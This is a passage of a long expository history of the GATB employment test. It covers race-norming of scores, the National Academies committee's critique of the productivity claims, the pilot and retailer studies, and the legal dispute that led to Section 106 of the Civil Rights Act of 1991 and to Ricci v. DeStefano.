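Referring applicants in order of their within-group scores yields equal shares of each group only if the applicants resemble the workers whose scores were used to build the conversion tables. The service had used workers who happened to take the GATB in validity studies, and the committee called these groups of workers "idiosyncratic convenience samples." The data on Native Americans were especially weak. Applicants for a particular job could differ a good deal from the workers in the samples. If an employer required a certain level of schooling, for example, the remaining applicants would have more similar scores and probably a smaller gap between groups. The national tables would then add too many points to minority scores.

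The service also calculated the gap in a way that exaggerated it. The committee gave an example with two jobs:

| | Minority scores | Majority scores | Gap in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 7, 12, 17, 20 | 18, 22 | 6 |
| Job 2 | 15, 19 | 19, 23, 25, 25 | 6 |
| Both jobs pooled | average 15 | average 22 | 7 |

The gap is 6 points in each job. Pooling the jobs raises it to 7, because a larger share of the minority workers are in the job where everyone scores lower. The service used the pooled figure, even though applicants compete only with others seeking the same job. The committee recommended calculating the gap separately for each job, using applicants instead of workers, and then averaging the results. Separate norms for every job in every town would have been impractical.

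These errors were probably modest on average but larger in some jobs. Across the 72 studies, the median gap was 0.85 standard deviations, but it was below 0.65 in a quarter of the jobs and above 1.10 in another quarter. If the gap had varied only by chance, these figures would have been 0.74 and 0.96. When the committee applied the service's adjustment with a cutoff that accepted half of the white workers in each job, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55 percent.

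Real applicant pools differ less from broad norms than this might suggest. In *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms* (1994), Sackett and Ostgaard compared applicants for 80 jobs with a broad norm group. In nine out of ten jobs, the standard deviation of applicants' scores was within 20 percent of the norm group's. If both the spread of scores and a one-standard-deviation gap between the groups' averages were 10 percent smaller among applicants than in the tables, an office referring 20 percent of majority applicants would refer about 23 percent of minority applicants.

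Better tables would have corrected such errors but would not have improved the test's predictions. A later panel said in the National Academies' *Developing New Norms* that new norms were necessary but not sufficient for continued use of the GATB in referral, because the test's validity would still be modest and its adverse impact high.

The tables also depended on applicants' own reports of their race or ethnicity. The committee expected that if the VG-GATB system became an important route to jobs, some people might claim minority status at the Employment Service office but not at work. The employer would then read a percentile from the Black or Hispanic table as if it came from the table for everyone else.

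### Choosing different questions

Another option was to change the test so that the groups' scores differed less. In 1976 five Black candidates failed the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents, which the Educational Testing Service had written. The Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on their behalf, and the 1984 settlement created what testing specialists call the Golden Rule procedure.

Under the procedure, test writers must first use, wherever they can, questions that at least 40 percent of all candidates answer correctly and on which Black and white candidates' success rates differ by no more than 15 percentage points. They start with the questions that have the smallest differences.

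The committee thought the method would make tests worse without reducing the gap much. Groups' rates of correct answers differ least on very easy or very hard questions. Suppose, for simplicity, that people answer a question correctly whenever their ability is above a certain level, and that two groups' average abilities are one standard deviation apart. On a question of medium difficulty, 69 percent of the higher-scoring group and 31 percent of the other might answer correctly, a difference of 38 points. The rates might be 99 and 93 percent on a very easy question and 7 and 1 percent on a very hard one, a difference of 6 points in each case. The 40 percent minimum removes the hard questions, so the method favors easy ones.

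A test of easy questions can separate weak candidates from the rest, which may be enough for a license. But it distinguishes poorly between average and strong candidates, and the VG-GATB system needed that distinction because it referred candidates in order from the highest score down.

People who had watched the procedure in operation disagreed about the results. A member of the GATB committee who had also served on the advisory committee that followed the Illinois exam for three years reported a consensus that the gap had narrowed only modestly. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) wrote in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* that there was significant evidence that the settlement worked. Shapiro had represented Golden Rule on the same advisory committee, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented the company. Both judgments could be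 right if success meant some reduction in the gap, but the Employment Service needed to remove nearly all of it.

The procedure also assumes that a difference in success rates between groups is a sign of a bad question. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) calls this definition of bias unacceptable because groups may answer differently for other reasons, such as the quality of their schools.

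Illinois kept the idea anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's *Insurance producers; examination statistics* requires the state to choose questions by a method that its advisory committee recommended in 1991, or by another that is equally good at minimizing differences in pass rates. As of January 2025, the law was due to expire on January 1, 2027. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *2025 Candidate Performance Report* (2026) includes pass rates by ethnicity going back to 1985.

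Psychologists later proposed banding, which treats scores as tied if measurement error could easily explain the difference between them. An employer can then choose among the tied applicants on other grounds. On the Wonderlic, a common employment test with a reliability of 0.88, a band at the usual 95 percent level is 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost exactly the gap between the Black and white averages. Gottfredson objected that a higher score still predicts better performance on average, even when the difference could be due to chance, so treating the scores as equal gives up some of the test's value. Only banding with a preference for minority applicants came close to removing adverse impact.

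### What the scores told employers and applicants

The committee supported score adjustment but called the way offices reported the results "deceptive." Offices gave applicants their percentiles without explaining that the scores compared them only with people of their own race or ethnicity. A Black applicant at the 50th percentile would naturally think that half of all test takers had scored lower, but on some of the GATB's composites, the same score would have been at the 16th percentile among white test takers.

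Employers got an explanation of the method, but they didn't get the conversion tables or learn whether and how the office had adjusted a particular score. They could easily assume that two applicants at the 70th percentile had done equally well on the test and would do equally well on the job. According to Gottfredson, few employers understood the adjustment even when told about it.

Percentiles among all test takers would also have been misleading, because they make small differences in expected performance look large. If a test's validity is 0.3, someone who scores at the 16th percentile will perform, on average, at about the 38th percentile on the job. An employer who saw only the test percentile might dismiss an applicant with a reasonable chance of doing well.

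The committee therefore proposed reporting two numbers to both employers and applicants. One was the within-group percentile, with the group named. The other was the applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker, calculated from the unadjusted score and the test's validity. The table shows the committee's examples for a validity of 0.3.

| Percentile within own group | Chance for a Black applicant | Chance for a Hispanic applicant | Chance for another applicant |
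|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| 84 | 50% | 56% | 60% |

An employer could see that a Black applicant at the 84th percentile and a white applicant at the 50th had the same chance of doing better than average, and that a white applicant's chance rose only from 40 percent at the 16th percentile to 60 percent at the 84th. But naming the norm group would have told the employer each applicant's race or ethnicity, which the existing reports left out. The committee thought this would help employers who were trying to hire more minority workers, but employers who wanted to avoid hiring them would have seen it too.

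## The productivity gains claimed for testing

The Employment Service promoted the VG-GATB system with very large dollar figures. A summary of John Hunter's research, issued by the Labor Department in 1983, claimed that the service could raise American industry's productivity by $50 billion to $100 billion in the coming year. Hunter's report put the gain at $79.36 billion a year for employers who hired through the service. The National Academies committee called $1.5 billion to $10 billion more plausible in *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, and it doubted that anyone should publish a dollar figure.

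### Brogden's formula

Hunter used a formula that Hubert Brogden, an Army psychologist, had worked out in the 1940s:

gain per worker per year = validity × spread of productivity × average score of those selected

The spread is the standard deviation of what applicants would produce in a year, in dollars or as a percentage of wages. The average score is how many standard deviations above the average applicant the people hired score. If the validity is 0.3 and the spread is $3,000 a year, people who score one standard deviation above average will produce, on average, $900 a year more than applicants picked at random.

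The last term depends on how selective the employer can be. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of applicants average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean and the top half average 0.80. The top nine-tenths average only 0.20, and an employer who takes everyone gains nothing from testing.

Hunter assumed a validity of 0.5, a spread of 40 percent of wages, and one hire for every ten applicants, which gives a factor of 1.76. The product of 0.5, 40 and 1.76 is a gain of about 35 percent of wages. In 1980 the service placed 4 million people in jobs that paid an average of $16,000 a year. The average American job lasted 3.6 years, so the 4 million would earn about $230 billion in that time, and 35 percent of that is about $80 billion. The committee put its own numbers into the same formula.

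| | Hunter | Committee | Committee, if nine in ten applicants find work anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spread of productivity (share of wages) | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Average score of those selected | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Gain per worker per year | 35% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Years of gains counted | 3.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for people placed in 1980 | $80 billion | $10.75 billion | $1.5 billion |

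The committee counted 3 years instead of 3.6 because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now.

### The disputed inputs

The largest reduction between the first two columns comes from lowering the validity from 0.5 to 0.2, which by itself cuts $80 billion to about $32 billion. The committee had estimated the test's validity at about 0.3, but an employer gains only as far as the test predicts better than the method it replaces. Brogden's formula compares tested workers with workers picked at random. Hunter defended this comparison by asserting that the service's existing counseling "is equivalent to random selection." The committee saw no convincing evidence that the interviewers' choices were worthless, and some employers also screened the people the service sent them.

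Hunter's assumption that employers had been hiring at random also conflicted with his own validity estimate of 0.5. He had reached that figure partly by correcting for range restriction, which random hiring would not have caused.

Suppose an employer's interviews have a validity of 0.10 and the test has a validity of 0.30. Even if the two are unrelated, the best combination of them has a validity of only about 0.32, so adding the test raises validity by 0.22. The committee thought the gain would usually be between 0.1, for employers who already chose reasonably well, and 0.3, for those who chose almost at random, and it used the midpoint, 0.2.

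Hunter based the 40 percent spread on eight figures. Six, for jobs such as grocery clerk and drill-press operator, averaged 16 percent. The other two, 55 percent for computer programmers and 60 percent for budget analysts, came from asking supervisors how many dollars an average worker and a very good one were worth. The average of all eight is 26 percent. It comes close to 40 only if the two supervisor estimates get as much weight as the other six figures combined, although few programmers or budget analysts came to the service. Hunter and his colleagues later lowered their estimate for simple jobs to 15 percent.

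The ratio of one hire to ten applicants came from what Hunter called an informal inquiry. At that ratio, the service would have needed 40 million applicants in 1980. In program year 1987 it placed one applicant in six, or perhaps one in four excluding people who registered only to claim benefits. The committee's figure of 1.40 assumes one in five. Using one in six would raise its estimated gain from 5.6 to 6 percent, so the exact ratio matters little.

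The gain depends much more on what happens to the applicants whom the service doesn't place. There were 16 million of them in 1987, and many already had jobs or would find them some other way. A low scorer whom the office never calls will still work somewhere, and their output belongs in the total. If nine in ten applicants end up working, the gain falls to 0.8 percent.

All of these estimates treat supervisors' ratings as a measure of productivity. The committee said the test's correlation with actual output could be higher or lower than its correlation with ratings, and nobody had the data to tell which. Zeidner and Johnson (1989), in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*, argued that testing saves money, but they pointed out that such calculations add up individual workers' output. This method suits salespeople better than people who work in teams, where members affect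 one another's work.

The committee published its own dollar figures "with great ambivalence," because it feared they would encourage the service to keep quoting such numbers. It recommended that officials stop making dollar estimates.

### Selecting workers and matching them to jobs

Even $1.5 billion would not have been a gain for the country. If employers who use the service get better workers, other employers have to hire from a weaker pool. The economy as a whole is like an employer who must hire every applicant, and Brogden's formula gives a gain of zero for that employer.

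A test can raise national output only by changing who does which job. Suppose one standard deviation on the test adds $3,000 a year to a worker's output in one job and $1,000 in another, and two workers score one standard deviation above and below the average. With the higher scorer in the first job, the pair produces $2,000 a year more than two average workers would (3,000 − 1,000). If they swap jobs, the pair produces $2,000 less than two average workers would. But if one standard deviation adds $3,000 in both jobs, the total is the same either way, and the test affects only which employer gets the better worker.

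Matching can also use the fact that people are good at different things. Brogden (1946), in *An Approach to the Problem of Differential Prediction*, set out a way to choose people for several jobs from one group of applicants. In 1959 he derived the gain from doing this, which Zeidner and Johnson give as:

gain = v × √(1 − r) × U

Here v is the validity, r is the correlation between the predictions for different jobs, and U is the gain if the predictions were perfect and uncorrelated. Brogden assumed that ability had the same effect on output in every job. If the people predicted to be the best bookkeepers are always those predicted to be the best machine operators, r is 1 and matching gains nothing. At a correlation of 0.80, matching still produces 45 percent of the gain it would produce with uncorrelated predictions.

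Zeidner and Johnson cite a sample of 7,500 Army applicants to show how much people's strengths vary. In that sample, 56 percent reached the average on a test of general ability, but 80 percent reached the average in their best area. An army that assigns people by their best area can therefore give most of them work they are better than average at.

The VG-GATB formulas were badly suited to this kind of matching because the scores for the two main families, IV and V, both combined the cognitive and psychomotor composites. Even if those composites had been uncorrelated and equally spread out, the two families' scores would have had a correlation of 0.85, leaving 39 percent of the possible gain. The composites were in fact positively correlated, so the correlation between the families' scores was higher and the gain smaller. The committee concluded that the five families were inadequate for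 matching.

Raising a test's average validity does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Zeidner and Johnson report that the Army used nine combinations of tests to assign recruits to nine families of jobs, but only two of the combinations predicted performance better in their own family than in the others. They thought test developers had spent two decades raising average validity while neglecting the differences between jobs.

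Hunter and Frank Schmidt proposed another source of gains in 1982. They divided the labor force into four groups, from managers and professionals down to semiskilled and unskilled workers, and assumed that the spread of productivity rises in proportion to pay. If so, assigning people by a single ability can raise total output, because high scorers increase output in well-paid jobs more than low scorers reduce it in low-paid ones. In their most cautious version, average output among managers and professionals rose from $12,818 to $13,815 a year, while in the lowest group it fell from $4,883 to $4,549. The overall average rose by $130, a total of $13.5 billion for 104 million workers. Using different abilities for different jobs nearly doubled the gain to $26.8 billion, and assuming a much larger spread raised it to $152.6 billion.

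The committee thought this approach promising. With its own inputs, the model implied that national output would rise by 1.1 percent if employers tested for one ability and 2.1 percent if they tested for several. One percent of output was worth $45 billion in 1987. But the model assumed that every employer in the country would use tests in the best possible way, and very few studies supported its premise that the spread of productivity rises with pay.

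The baseline was again random assignment, although managers and laborers do not get their jobs at random. To allow for this, Hunter and Schmidt suggested counting only the difference between their two versions, which is about 1 percent on the committee's inputs. That assumes the labor market already sorts people perfectly by general ability and not at all by their particular strengths. Most economists' models assumed that workers already choose the jobs that suit them best, so they could not be used to estimate the gain from better matching.

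Economists still study the problem. *Multidimensional Sorting* (2025) examines who should replace each current jobholder to maximize total output, given a fixed set of workers and jobs. This framing includes displaced workers in the calculation.

### The pilot studies

The service had planned an ambitious program of pilot studies to test its claims, but budget cuts prevented most of it. Most states only counted placements before and after the change, at a time of recession and large staff cuts. The committee found five formal studies and reviewed them in its National Academies Press report. All five reported improvements, but only one met rigorous standards.

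A study in North Carolina compared seven offices that adopted the system with the state's other 48, and separately with seven of those 48 that had similar staffing and unemployment. Between 1981 and 1982, the pilot offices had larger increases in referrals, placements, placements per staff member and share of local hiring. But the pilot offices were all in one part of the state. They had also started almost one standard deviation below the matched offices in placements per staff member, so they may have been recovering from a bad year. And they tested so few of their applicants that it is hard to credit the test with the improvement.

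The same researcher then surveyed 295 North Carolina employers. Of the 173 who had hired anyone during the pilot, 52 percent said the new system made the service more useful and 44 percent said applicants had improved. But the interviewers worked at the pilot sites, and they began by telling employers that higher test scores had been linked to success on the job. Some of the employers may also never have received a tested applicant.

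A new Philip Morris plant hired 1,200 of 32,000 applicants, about one in 27, using application forms, the GATB, interviews with physical exams, and unpaid training. It had 59 percent fewer quality defects and 58 percent fewer disciplinary actions than an older plant that did not use the test. But a plant this selective might get good workers without any test, and the study did not report whether the older plant had been as selective in other ways or whether the new plant's higher scorers did better work.

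Chrysler compared 246 workers hired through the GATB with 890 people who had transferred from other plants or been rehired. The new workers did better on almost every measure, but their main rating from supervisors was only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average for all employees. They may also have been working harder because they were on probation.

The rigorous study followed sewing machine operators at five plants in Virginia. Researchers tested 751 women before they started work, but the company did not use the scores to hire them. The operators did piecework, so production records showed each one's output. Operators in the top quarter of scores took an average of 13.6 weeks to reach a pace that earned $4.79 an hour, while those in the bottom quarter took 16.4. Experience made a larger difference. Experienced operators took 11.1 weeks and inexperienced ones 15.4. The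 correlations between scores and monthly production ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, and they did not need correcting for range restriction because the company had not hired on the scores.

This is good evidence that the test modestly predicted output. But because nobody was hired by score, the study could not show how a company's switch to the test would affect its own output or anyone else's.

### A retailer that introduced a test

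Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied such a switch. Between June 1999 and June 2000, a national retailer with 1,363 stores replaced paper application forms with computer kiosks, which gave applicants a 100-question personality test. Store managers still interviewed applicants and made the hiring decisions, but they now saw each applicant's score and a color code. The retailer strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the lowest quarter, coded red. Scarborough worked for the test's supplier, but the agreement that gave Autor the data placed no limits on their conclusions beyond factual accuracy.

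The stores adopted the kiosks at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at stores that had the test with changes over the same months at stores that did not yet have it. They had records on 33,924 hires, a quarter of whom had taken the test. The retailer had introduced the test to reduce turnover, so the researchers measured how long workers stayed. Tested workers stayed 18 to 22 days longer on average, a gain of 10 to 12 percent.

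Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than white applicants on average, and 28 percent of them were coded red, compared with 21 percent of white applicants. Even so, the estimated change in each group's share of hires was under half a percentage point and could easily have been due to chance. Tested Black and white workers stayed about 23 days longer than untested workers of the same race. The estimate for Hispanic workers was 13 days, but it was too imprecise to establish a real difference.

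Autor and Scarborough explain these results with a model in which a test's effect on minority hiring depends on the method it supplements. If interviews already led managers to expect the same average difference between groups as the test does, adding the test helps them choose better within each group without shifting jobs between groups. If the interviews were more favorable to minority applicants than the test is, minority hiring falls. The pattern at the retailer best fit a simulation in which neither the interviews nor the test was biased. But length of stay is an imperfect measure of productivity, and it could reflect bias if managers treated Black workers worse.

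The study shows that a test on which minority applicants score lower does not have to reduce minority hiring, but it doesn't establish that the GATB would have been harmless without score adjustment. The gap in GATB scores was about five times as large as the gap in the study. The Employment Service's interviewers had also been referring minority applicants roughly in proportion to their numbers. By Autor and Scarborough's reasoning, switching from this practice to ranking by raw score would reduce minority referrals.

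The retailer's gain was also private. If the test picked out people who would have stayed longer in any job, other employers lost the workers the retailer gained. Autor and Scarborough could not tell how much of the gain came from better matches, and thought the benefit to society was unlikely to exceed the benefit to the firm.

A claim that a matching system raises output therefore needs more evidence than accurate predictions. Evaluators should compare the system with the way people found those jobs before, using a measure of the work those people went on to do. Trials of AI recommendations can make this comparison, but they also need to follow the people the system passed over and the employers who hired them instead. The whole economy gains only if the system fills jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty or moves people into work where their particular abilities count for more.

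## The legal dispute and the ban on race-norming

In the mid-1970s, before the government adopted race-norming, E. F. Wonderlic & Associates, which sold tests of cognitive ability, began promoting an "Ethnic Conversion Table" to employers. Taylor, in *Rigging Test Scores By Race*, quotes the advice that came with it: "Select the best-suited individuals by ethnic class." The Employment Service introduced its own tables with the VG-GATB system in 1981, and offices used them for five years before the Justice Department objected.

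### Why employers wanted adjusted scores

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued its first guidelines on tests in 1966. These guidelines treated every test as suspect and required it to relate to the job. The 1970 guidelines introduced the idea of adverse impact, as the civil rights lawyer Patrick Patterson recounts in a paper in Gifford's collection *Test Policy and the Politics of Opportunity Allocation* (1989). After *Griggs*, an employer had to justify a test only if it screened out one group disproportionately.

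Employers could therefore comply either by validating the test, which might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or by removing its adverse impact. The 1978 federal guidelines allowed the second option. Official explanations issued a year later strongly suggested that the new procedure would then need no validation, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*.

Adjusting scores was an easy way to remove adverse impact, but it exposed employment offices to a different kind of lawsuit. In the earlier example, an office refers 200 of 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom belong to a minority. If it ranks them by raw score, it refers 26 percent of majority applicants and 6 percent of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.23, and a rejected Black applicant could claim disparate impact. If it ranks them by within-group score, it refers 20 percent of each group, but about 42 majority applicants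 lose a referral, and each could claim disparate treatment.

An employer could answer the first claim by proving that the test was valid, and the second by pointing to a lawful affirmative action plan. Neither defense was sure to succeed, and the committee could understand if employers felt "a bit like Alice in Wonderland."

### The Justice Department's challenge

In November 1986 Wm. Bradford Reynolds, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, wrote to the director of the Employment Service that within-group scoring was illegal. Reynolds argued that the Constitution allows racial preferences "only as a last resort," to remedy persistent and egregious discrimination by a specific employer. The service's offices adjusted scores for every vacancy, whether or not the employer had discriminated. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education*, decided that year, the Supreme Court had rejected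 discrimination in society at large as a reason for preferences that burden other people.

Reynolds also cited section 703(j), under which Title VII does not require employers to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. This argument was weaker because a law that does not require preferences may still permit them, and since 1978 the Supreme Court had read Title VII as permitting some voluntary ones.

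That winter the Justice and Labor departments reached a truce. Offices that already used the system could continue, but the service would not extend it to others until the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

Robert Delahunty presented the Justice Department's position to the committee in 1988. He complained that some judges, influenced by an "equality of results" doctrine, demanded so much proof of validity that many employers quietly adjusted their hiring numbers instead. He thought employers could lawfully use raw scores without a formal validation study, because they needed only a legitimate business reason and ample evidence showed that the GATB predicted performance. He relied on *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, in which four justices had just proposed a lighter burden of proof for employers.

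The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law read the cases differently. In 1979 the Supreme Court had let a private company consider race when admitting workers to a new training program for skilled jobs. In 1987 it had let a public agency promote a woman over a man with a slightly higher rating, when none of the 238 people in that job category was a woman. Appeals courts had also approved score adjustments, including 250 extra points for each minority candidate on a promotion exam in a New York case.

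These precedents did not fit the GATB well. The New York court had evidence that the exam underpredicted minority candidates' performance, whereas the GATB tended to overpredict it. The two Supreme Court cases involved employers choosing their own workers, while the Employment Service was choosing workers for other employers. The best precedent was a later settlement in the New York dispute, in which the same court approved separate score distributions for minority and other candidates simply because the existing ranking had an adverse impact.

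Other courts were less willing to allow such adjustments. In 1987 one appeals court rejected San Francisco's attempt to remove an adverse impact on women by reweighting three police tests. Another rejected the practice of choosing firefighters in Washington, D.C., from separate lists by race, sex and ethnic group.

The committee declined to say which side was right. It doubted that the service could call its adjustments affirmative action, since the service was not the employer. Their legality would then depend on whether the courts accepted a general adjustment as a way to prevent adverse impact. Congress banned race-norming before the Supreme Court had to decide.

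### What *Pegues* decided

The courts had not approved the GATB, although promotional literature for the VG-GATB system used *Pegues v. Mississippi State Employment Service* to suggest that they had. In the 1980 trial ruling, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi wrote that the GATB was "not at issue." The dispute was about three short batteries drawn from it, for table workers, practical nurses and nurse aides.

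The judge heard evidence about the service's tests in general, some of it from John Hunter, and found that they were fair to minority groups. The judge also accepted the main idea behind validity generalization, that a test's validity hardly changes with the location, the exact duties or the applicants. But the appeals court upheld the result on testing because the plaintiffs had failed to prove adverse impact. Without that proof, Politz wrote, a court may not inquire into a test's validity.

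The plaintiffs' figures had large gaps. In 1971, 32 Black and 13 white applicants scored "below norm" on the table worker test, but the office could still refer those near the top of that range. For nurse aides, the plaintiffs' expert compared the referral rates of Black and other applicants without knowing which of them had taken the test. Richard Seymour, the plaintiffs' lawyer, later argued against the VG-GATB system before the committee.

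The trial court also ruled in 1980, before the VG-GATB system existed. Neither court evaluated a system that ranked applicants for nearly every job or adjusted their scores by group. An employer who took *Pegues* as legal protection was relying on a ruling that one set of plaintiffs had failed to prove their case about one local office.

### The moral arguments

The committee also reviewed the wider debate about racial preferences. Opponents held that the law should ignore race whatever the purpose, and that people should get jobs as individuals and on merit. They objected that preferences make particular white applicants bear the burden of discrimination they had no part in. They also pointed out that the people who benefited from preferences in university admissions often came from privileged families.

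Those who favored compensation argued that slavery and segregation had left Black Americans so far behind in schooling and wealth that equal treatment alone would keep them there. Burke Marshall, who had held Reynolds's post under Kennedy and Johnson, answered the point about individuals by arguing that discrimination had worked against a people, so the remedy had to reach the whole people and not only those who could prove a personal injury.

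The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe proposed an "antisubjugation principle," under which courts would judge government actions by their effect on groups the law had once oppressed, rather than by whether an official was bigoted. Under this principle, ranking by raw score would need more justification than adjusting the scores. But Tribe was arguing for a change in the law. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a test for police recruits, the Supreme Court had held that unequal results do not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose.

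The compensation argument matched within-group scoring only loosely, because the tables raised the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants from comfortable homes and did nothing for poor white applicants from bad schools. Marshall's reply justifies this only to someone who already accepts that compensation is owed to a group. Supporters also noted that the Employment Service already gave veterans preference by referring them first. Opponents could answer that veterans had earned their preference by serving.

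### From the leaked tables to Congress

In its 1988 interim report, the committee considered giving employers both raw and within-group scores. In its 1989 final report, it endorsed adjusting the scores. The practice was still little known in the summer of 1990, when a government whistleblower gave the conversion tables to the *Richmond Times-Dispatch*.

Robert Holland, an editor at that newspaper, told the story of one applicant, Larry Holman, in Reason's *Civil Rights*. Holman, a shipping supervisor, had lost his job when an Iowa factory closed, and he took the GATB in Virginia in December 1989. According to a handout he received, a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49 percent of test takers nationwide. But the office compared him only with applicants in the "other" group. The company he had applied to then wrote that it was making his file inactive because of his low scores.

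The press most often cited the example of a raw score of 300 for bookkeeping work, which became a percentile score of 83 for a Black applicant, 67 for a Hispanic applicant and 45 for a white or Asian applicant. Since 300 is an average score, a single table for everyone would have given about 50. The conversion therefore lowered white applicants' percentiles only slightly, but it put them far behind minority applicants with the same raw score. Holman's scores might have been too low for the company with or without the conversion.

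Evan Kemp, the chairman of the EEOC, called the practice "condescending and inequitable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Seymour replied that raw scores were often misleading, because more white applicants had attended schools that gave standardized tests and so knew what to expect. The article also reported that 18 million people a year took the service's tests, but that is close to the total number who applied to the service for any reason. Six months later, the newspaper's *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* gave a more plausible figure of 600,000 a year for the GATB.

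Accounts also conflict about whether the government suspended the test. *Reason* reported that Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole suspended it in July 1990. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote in June 1991 that a two-year moratorium might take effect soon. In December, it wrote that the department had suspended its scoring policy.

Official notices show that in July 1990 the U.S. Department of Labor proposed to stop using the GATB for referral for about two years while it improved the test. The department reported comments from 1,523 people and organizations. Many opposed the suspension, including employers, apprenticeship councils, unions and testing organizations, while groups representing particular kinds of workers generally supported it. The department put off its decision while Congress debated a civil rights bill, then rejected the suspension in December 1991, so it never took effect nationally.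 In the same notice, the department ordered an immediate end to score adjustment, so some offices had probably kept adjusting scores until then.

Meanwhile, race-norming had become part of a larger fight over quotas. Gottfredson reports that EEOC staff had used the committee's reasoning to threaten several large companies with lawsuits unless they adjusted their test scores. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of the 1990 civil rights bill, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed as a quota bill. Gottfredson thought judges might have read that bill as requiring race-norming.

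In March 1991 the House Judiciary Committee voted 21 to 13, along party lines, against a ban on race-norming proposed by Republican Henry Hyde. But the Democrats were trying to show that their new bill had nothing to do with quotas, and defending adjusted scores made that harder. They soon accepted a ban, which passed with almost no opposition.

### Section 106

Bush signed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 that November. Section 106 applies to the "selection or referral of applicants or candidates for employment or promotion." It forbids three things when they are done on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin:

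- adjusting the scores of employment-related tests
- using different cutoff scores for them
- otherwise altering their results.

The ban applied to the Employment Service, although the service hired nobody, because the section includes the word "referral". The first prohibition covers within-group percentiles, bonus points and the committee's performance-based adjustment. The second covers separate pass marks. The section makes no exception for small adjustments or for tests that predict poorly, so the committee's argument about the GATB's modest validity no longer mattered legally. The section also covers sex, so its wording also applies to separate norms for men and women on personality and physical tests.

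The law that banned race-norming, the easiest way to remove adverse impact, also made unadjusted tests harder for employers to defend. In 1989 the Supreme Court had adopted the lighter burden of proof for employers that Delahunty favored. Congress now required an employer whose practice had a disparate impact to demonstrate that the practice was "job related" and "consistent with business necessity."

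### The argument after the ban

In November 1994, *American Psychologist* published two articles on the subject. Sackett and Wilk compared methods of adjusting scores, and Gottfredson asked whether the committee's recommendation followed from its science.

Gottfredson pointed out that the profession's 1985 testing standards treated bias as a technical matter and fairness as a social and political one. The GATB was unbiased by those standards and failed only the committee's fairness criterion, which a test could meet only by being biased in favor of the lower-scoring group.

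She also argued that the committee's idea of fairness contradicts itself, because a cutoff that treats good workers of both races fairly can be unfair to poor performers. In her simulation with the carpenters, adjustment passed 87 percent of good Black workers and 85 percent of good white workers, but 59 percent of poorly performing Black workers and 45 percent of poorly performing white workers.

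The contradiction comes from sorting workers into only two grades, which the committee's formula does not do. If the test's validity and the spread of scores are the same in both groups, the adjustment gives equal performers the same chance of passing at every level of performance.

Her most useful proposal was to put a value on each kind of correct and mistaken decision, so that everyone could see the moral judgment involved. Her simulated adjustment passed two extra poor workers for each extra good one, so it was an improvement only for someone who thinks that giving one good worker a chance is worth at least as much as avoiding two poor hires. The committee might have accepted that tradeoff, but its data could not show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, so its recommendation was consistent with its science but did not follow from it.

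Gottfredson also predicted that the search for ways around adverse impact would continue after the ban, since the legal pressure remained. She saw banding, which treats similar scores as ties, as the next attempt. Taylor had warned before the ban that employers might stop testing.

### What became of the GATB

In December 1991 the Labor Department announced it would spend $6 million to improve the test. States could keep using unadjusted scores but remained responsible for obeying civil rights law. The department recommended treating the GATB as one factor among several. Two years later, a department summary that Uhalde (1993) sent to the National Research Council described this advice as a prohibition on using the test alone.

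Most state agencies stopped using the GATB for referral because unadjusted scores exposed them to disparate impact claims, so Taylor's prediction came true for the Employment Service itself.

Research on the test continued, and the department planned new forms, less time pressure, better security, new norms and a computerized version that would choose questions to suit each person. It also looked for ways to narrow the score gaps between groups. In its reply, the testing board of the National Academies doubted that small changes would make the GATB much more valid or reduce its adverse impact. It did not consider computerizing the existing test a reasonable investment. It recommended looking at other kinds of evidence, such as applicants' backgrounds and abilities that cognitive tests do not measure.

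The test remained in use for some years outside the referral system. In 1999 the Labor Department was still reminding its apprenticeship staff that sponsors should not select people by GATB score alone. In the early 2000s the department turned the new forms into the O*NET Ability Profiler, which measures nine abilities much like the GATB's. The profiler is for career exploration and counseling, as the GATB had been before the VG-GATB system began two decades earlier, and employers are not supposed to use it for hiring.

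### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 54 percent of the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. Promotions were to come from the top of the list, so all ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Fearing a disparate impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results of both exams. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

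The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters in 2009. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that an employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates alone were not enough, because the city could still defend exams that were job-related.

Kennedy used section 106 to support this rule. He reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not take the larger step of discarding the test to get a better racial balance, unless it has that strong evidence. He also used the section to reject two alternatives to discarding the results. Banding the scores after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have been an illegal adjustment, and changing the weights of the written and oral exams might have been one too.

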